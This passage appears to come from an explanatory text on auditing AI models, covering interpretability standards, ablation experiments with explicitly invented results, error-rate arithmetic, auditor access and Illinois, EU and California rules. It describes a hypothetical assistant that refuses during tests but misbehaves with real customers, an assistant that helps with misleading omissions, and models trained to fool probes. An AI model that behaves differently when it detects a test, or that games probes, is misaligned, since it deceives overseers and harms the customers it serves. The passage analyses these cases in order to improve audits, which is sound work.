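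*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that inspectors find the same mechanism on other runs and after small changes. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that it implies something about how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

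Their example is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose all the doctors in its training text are men and all the men are doctors, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. An inspector could read this neuron as "this person is a doctor", which would make the program biased, or as "this person is a man", which would not. Both readings fit the results however often the inspector repeats the test on similar text. Their predictions differ only for new kinds of text, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

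### Rival explanations and what they predict

The source code should show whether a filter blocks the salesman's request before the model reads it. If there is no filter, at least four explanations remain: the assistant may be responding to the harm to the customer (A), the familiar wording (B), the harm, but only when the setting looks like a test (C), or what an imaginary inspector would object to. For each signal, the auditor writes down how removing it from the activations should affect a refusal in a setting that looks like a test.

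| Signal removed | Harm to the customer | Familiar wording | Harm, only in tests | Imaginary inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "customer misled" | helps | refuses | helps | helps |
| "familiar wording" | refuses | helps | refuses | refuses |
| "looks like a test" | refuses | refuses | helps | refuses |
| "an inspector would object" | refuses | refuses | refuses | helps |
| a random direction | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

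Each explanation predicts a different column of results, so the experiment could refute the claim. The last explanation predicts help in the first row because the assistant works out the inspector's objection from the fact that the customer would be misled.

The auditor should start with a behavioural test that varies the guarantee and the wording independently, which takes a few hundred short queries. If the refusals depend on the wording, the claim is false and the audit can stop. If they depend on the guarantee, the auditor needs directions for the signals in the table. The requests used to find these directions should vary the harm, the wording and the setting independently, giving eight combinations, or 800 requests at 100 per combination. The auditor could use requests about phones and tablets to find the directions and keep requests about washing machines for the test.

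Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding explanations to add to the list. If a feature for legal liability is active whenever the assistant refuses, the auditor should add a row and a column for legal liability.

The signal for the inspector's objection is the hardest to find. This inspector objects to exactly the messages that would mislead a customer, so labelling the shop's requests for "misled" and for "objectionable" gives the same labels and therefore the same direction, as in the example of the doctors and the men. The auditor has to find the direction for "objectionable" in other material, such as passages about regulators and complaints in which nobody deceives anyone.

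### Intervening, and then testing the unaltered assistant

Suppose the auditor tries each removal on 100 new misleading requests that the assistant refuses. (All the results in this example are invented.) Removing "customer misled" undoes 94 of the refusals, while removing "familiar wording" undoes 1, removing "looks like a test" undoes 3, and removing a random direction undoes 2. These results support the claim and count against B and C.

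Removing "an inspector would object" undoes 31, which no column predicts. One possible reason is that this direction, $o$, overlaps with the direction for "customer misled", $m$. If both have length 1, the auditor can take out the shared part:

$$o_\perp = o - (m^\top o)\,m.$$

If removing $o_\perp$ undoes only 4 refusals, the overlap probably explains most of the 31. That wouldn't rule out the imaginary inspector, because the assistant may represent the objection partly along $m$. The six refusals that remained after removing "customer misled" may mean that the removal was incomplete, which a new probe could check, or that a second mechanism produced them.

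The next step is to predict how the unaltered assistant will behave for customers. Suppose the auditor notices that the "customer misled" score is high for false statements but low for misleading omissions, such as when the salesman writes, "Tell her about the guarantee, but leave out the exclusions." If the claim is right, the assistant should help with such requests. The auditor records that prediction and gives 50 of these requests to a colleague, who sends them to the unaltered assistant and finds that it helps with 46.

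Here inspection pointed to a fault that the earlier behavioural tests had missed, and further behavioural testing confirmed it. Inspection alone could not have established this, because a low score on a probe might mean only that the probe was poor, and an intervention puts the network into an artificial state. The result also supports the claim about why the assistant refuses, but shows that the assistant is less honest than the claim suggests.

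To check that the finding is reproducible, a second team should write its own requests and find its own direction. This is a demanding test, since directions from two sets of scenarios agreed only weakly in Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral concepts. The second team's result should count as a replication if removing its direction undoes the same refusals.

The auditor could then report that, in this version of the assistant, refusals to state falsehoods about guarantees depend largely on a signal that the customer would be misled, and that the assistant usually helps with misleading omissions. The report should also list what remains unresolved: the six surviving refusals, the imaginary inspector, other languages, and any exception triggered by a condition absent from the requests. It should leave readers to judge whether the omissions are as bad as lies.

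Lee and colleagues doubt that current tools meet their three standards. They rate four families of methods and find none that clearly meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on | no | no | no |
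| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, and a particular claim can do better than its family. For example, a claim based on a probe is falsifiable if the probe is used with a recorded prediction and an intervention. But the ratings reflect a real danger, which Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call "explanation theater" in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They warn that compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny could give auditors false confidence in its safety.

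### Error rates

How much a clean inspection should reassure anyone depends on how often the method detects faults and how often it wrongly flags sound models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of models have a hidden fault, and that an inspection detects it in 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Of 2,000 models, 100 would have the fault and 1,900 would be sound.

| | Flagged | Clean result |
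|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty models | 90 | 10 |
| 1,900 sound models | 95 | 1,805 |

Of the 1,815 models with a clean result, 10 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is faulty from 5% to about 0.6%. Of the 185 flagged models, 90 are faulty, so a flag raises that probability to only about 49%. The figure is this low, even though the method seems very accurate, because sound models far outnumber faulty ones.

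In general, if $p$ is the initial suspicion, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the rate of false alarms,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

The value of a clean result falls quickly as the detection rate drops. The next table keeps $p$ and $a$ at 5%.

| Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06% | 51% |
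| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row the method flags faulty and sound models equally often, so its result carries no information.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of features inspected. If an inspector examines 20 unrelated features of a model that has nothing wrong with it, and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This is another reason to write down the predictions before the inspection.

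A second method helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same rates and independent errors, two clean results would lower the suspicion to about 0.06%. If both methods miss the same faults, the second clean result adds almost nothing. Behavioural tests and inspection look like a good pair because a system that recognises a test can change its behaviour without necessarily hiding the signal that inspection looks for. But multiplying their rates requires evidence that their errors are independent.

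Planted-fault tests are the obvious way to estimate the detection rate, but the results may not carry over to real faults. In AuditBench, the detection rate for the same faults depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them. Researchers also tend to plant faults they can describe, while an accidental fault may be of a kind nobody has named. As inspectors improve their tools on the available models with planted faults, the tools may become better at finding traces of planting than at finding faults.

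The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure because it requires models known to be sound. A model without a planted fault may still have a natural one, so an apparent false alarm could be correct. An auditor might therefore report a range. If the tool finds 90% of planted faults but could plausibly find as few as 20% of natural ones, a clean result leaves the probability of a fault between 0.6% and 4.2%.

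Someone also has to decide whether it is worse for an audit to condemn a sound system or to pass a faulty one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that an assistant is sound, the auditor has to produce strong evidence of a fault, whereas if the law presumes it is faulty, the developer carries the burden of proof. The choice of threshold then determines how often the audit makes each mistake.

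### How much access an auditor needs

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. Training data, the training procedure and the network's design are all informative, but the same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor must have access to the finished model to learn about the system people will use. Querying the model also exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor reuse the same test after the developer changes the network's design.

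They add that machines suit this kind of audit better than people do, because a company's recruiters could misreport their preferences, whereas the results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. Assistant C is a counterexample, since it behaves well in the audit and badly in the shop. Published evidence of evaluation awareness shows that the guarantee is too strong for current language models.

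Cen and Alur claim that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, while Casper and colleagues think it is insufficient. The two views are largely compatible, because Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not enough in every context and that an auditor should decide what further access is needed from the hypothesis under test. By that rule, an auditor who wants to tell A from the assistant with the imaginary inspector needs the activations, because no query separates the two, whereas queries may be enough to find out whether a hiring tool favours men.

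White-box access allows several kinds of test besides probes and ablation. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that search for a harmful change to the activations instead of a harmful prompt. Some failures are easier to find this way, and a model's resistance to such attacks is stronger evidence about its worst behaviour. They also give an example of internal evidence that a model lacks a flaw. Suppose an auditor fears that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that fact. This inference can fail, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

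None of this requires the developer to give the weights away. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor who can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it can do everything a full white-box auditor can do, apart from the copying. They describe several ways to arrange this:

- The developer runs the model on its own servers and offers an interface through which auditors can read activations, intervene and fine-tune.
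- Auditors develop their tests on a mock model to which they have complete access, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one.
- Auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

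An auditor without access to the weights might still be able to reconstruct them from certain products of weights and activations, whereas sharing a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also point out that a developer's staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

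### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than other American states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York, which also have laws on frontier models, requires such audits.

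The engrossed text of the bill requires that the auditor have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same requirement. The clause doesn't mention activations or weights, although the bill defines "model weight" elsewhere. The audit examines the developer's conduct, specifically whether it followed its published safety framework and the law's other requirements, and how good its internal controls are. If the framework relied on evidence from probes, an auditor could reasonably ask to rerun them, but if it relied on behavioural tests, the developer could reply that the test records were enough.

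The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, but it is not allowed to make payment depend on the result. The report must state the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a reader should be able to learn whether anyone looked inside the model. But the public gets a redacted copy, and according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The framework concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it would not cover an assistant that lies about phone guarantees.

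Seth and Sankarapu examined what evidence counts in practice under the European Union's AI Act. They read Article 55, on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, as generally accepting behavioural tests and documentation. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A map of the words that a model attended to could satisfy Article 14 without showing why the model gave its answer.

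California considered a stronger check in SB 1047, a bill that would have required third parties to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu say its successor, SB 53, kept the claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the means of verifying them with disclosure and incident reports.

### A certificate for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial rather than a new legal duty. It would extend the access some outside evaluators already have. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, and support it with ordinary refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence. An independent verifier would then try to reproduce the results.

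| Evidence | Minimum for a pass |
|---|---|
| A probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt falls under the claim | AUROC of at least 0.95 |
| An intervention showing which components the refusals depend on | a drop in refusals of at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | a positive change |

AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The verifier or another independent body would set the minimums before the evaluation, and the two sides could agree to raise them but not to lower them. The work would take place in a *secure enclave*, hardware that runs the model while keeping its weights and training data sealed, with a fixed computing budget such as one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the results failed to reproduce.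 Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could include a machine-readable certificate in its submission under Article 55, with the probe's AUROC, the size of the ablation effect, and a code identifying the enclave.

Publishing failures and fixing thresholds in advance are clear improvements on a developer's own account of its model, but the thresholds are less convincing. If refusal rates average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points between batches, a drop of 1.5 standard deviations takes the rate to 95%. On this reading, a component could pass as the basis of the refusals even though the model still refused 95% of requests without it.

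The comparison before and after training could also mislead. Developers are supposed to show that the probe's direction, or the circuit behind the refusals, emerged during safety training. But studies have found moral concepts in models without such training, so an honest assistant may have had the direction for "customer misled" before its safety training began. In that case, the training would have added only the link from that direction to the refusal, so developers should check whether the link emerged during training.

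Assistant C might also get the certificate. It represents the harm to the customer, refuses because of it during a test, and could have learned to do so in safety training. To catch C, the verifier would need a fourth kind of evidence, showing that an assistant still refuses when its internal representation of "looks like a test" is removed.

Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a developer could train a model to pass by giving it a signal that probes read easily but that has no effect in ordinary use. They hope that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. They think the strongest objection is that such certificates might merely replace weak behavioural assurance with weak internal assurance. If the trial can't make internal evidence reproducible, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They would also revise their view if internal evidence turned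 out to be no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones.

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, roughly 99 of every 100 replies these probes flagged would be honest.

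Model size is a practical obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think that secure enclaves can already run probes and smaller interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full interventions on models with more than 405 billion weights are still not feasible. Comparing a model before and after training also requires an earlier version of it, which the developer may not want to share.

### Checking the use as well as the model

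A certificate covers a model, but the customer is affected by how the shop uses that model. Konrad and colleagues propose Verification Coverage, a six-component measure of the arrangements around each use.

| Component | What it requires | In the phone shop |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | real use stays within the approved purpose | most logged requests concern the shop's products |
| Verifier Strength | someone or something can check the outputs | a clerk compares messages with the guarantee |
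| Monitoring Maturity | a sound plan for detecting failures after release | the shop reviews a random sample each week |
| Accountability Clarity | a named party is responsible | the contract names the shop's owner |
| Contestability | affected people can get reasons and appeal | customers can dispute what the assistant told them |
| Revocation Readiness | fixed conditions for withdrawing the system | three false messages in a month switch it off |

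Each component $v_i$ gets 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result for a deployment $d$ is the lowest of the six:

$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d).$$

Approval therefore requires all six components. Averaging them would let a shop offset having no appeals process with excellent monitoring. The rule is still lenient about quality, since a weekly review that catches half the false messages might count the same as one that catches nearly all of them. Adding measured error rates to the profile would help distinguish the two.

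Internal evidence, behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people can all support these components. The phone shop could score 1 on all six without anyone inspecting the model. That seems acceptable because a clerk can compare each message with the guarantee. It is harder to accept where nobody can check the output and the worry is that the model has a hidden aim. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of hidden aims.
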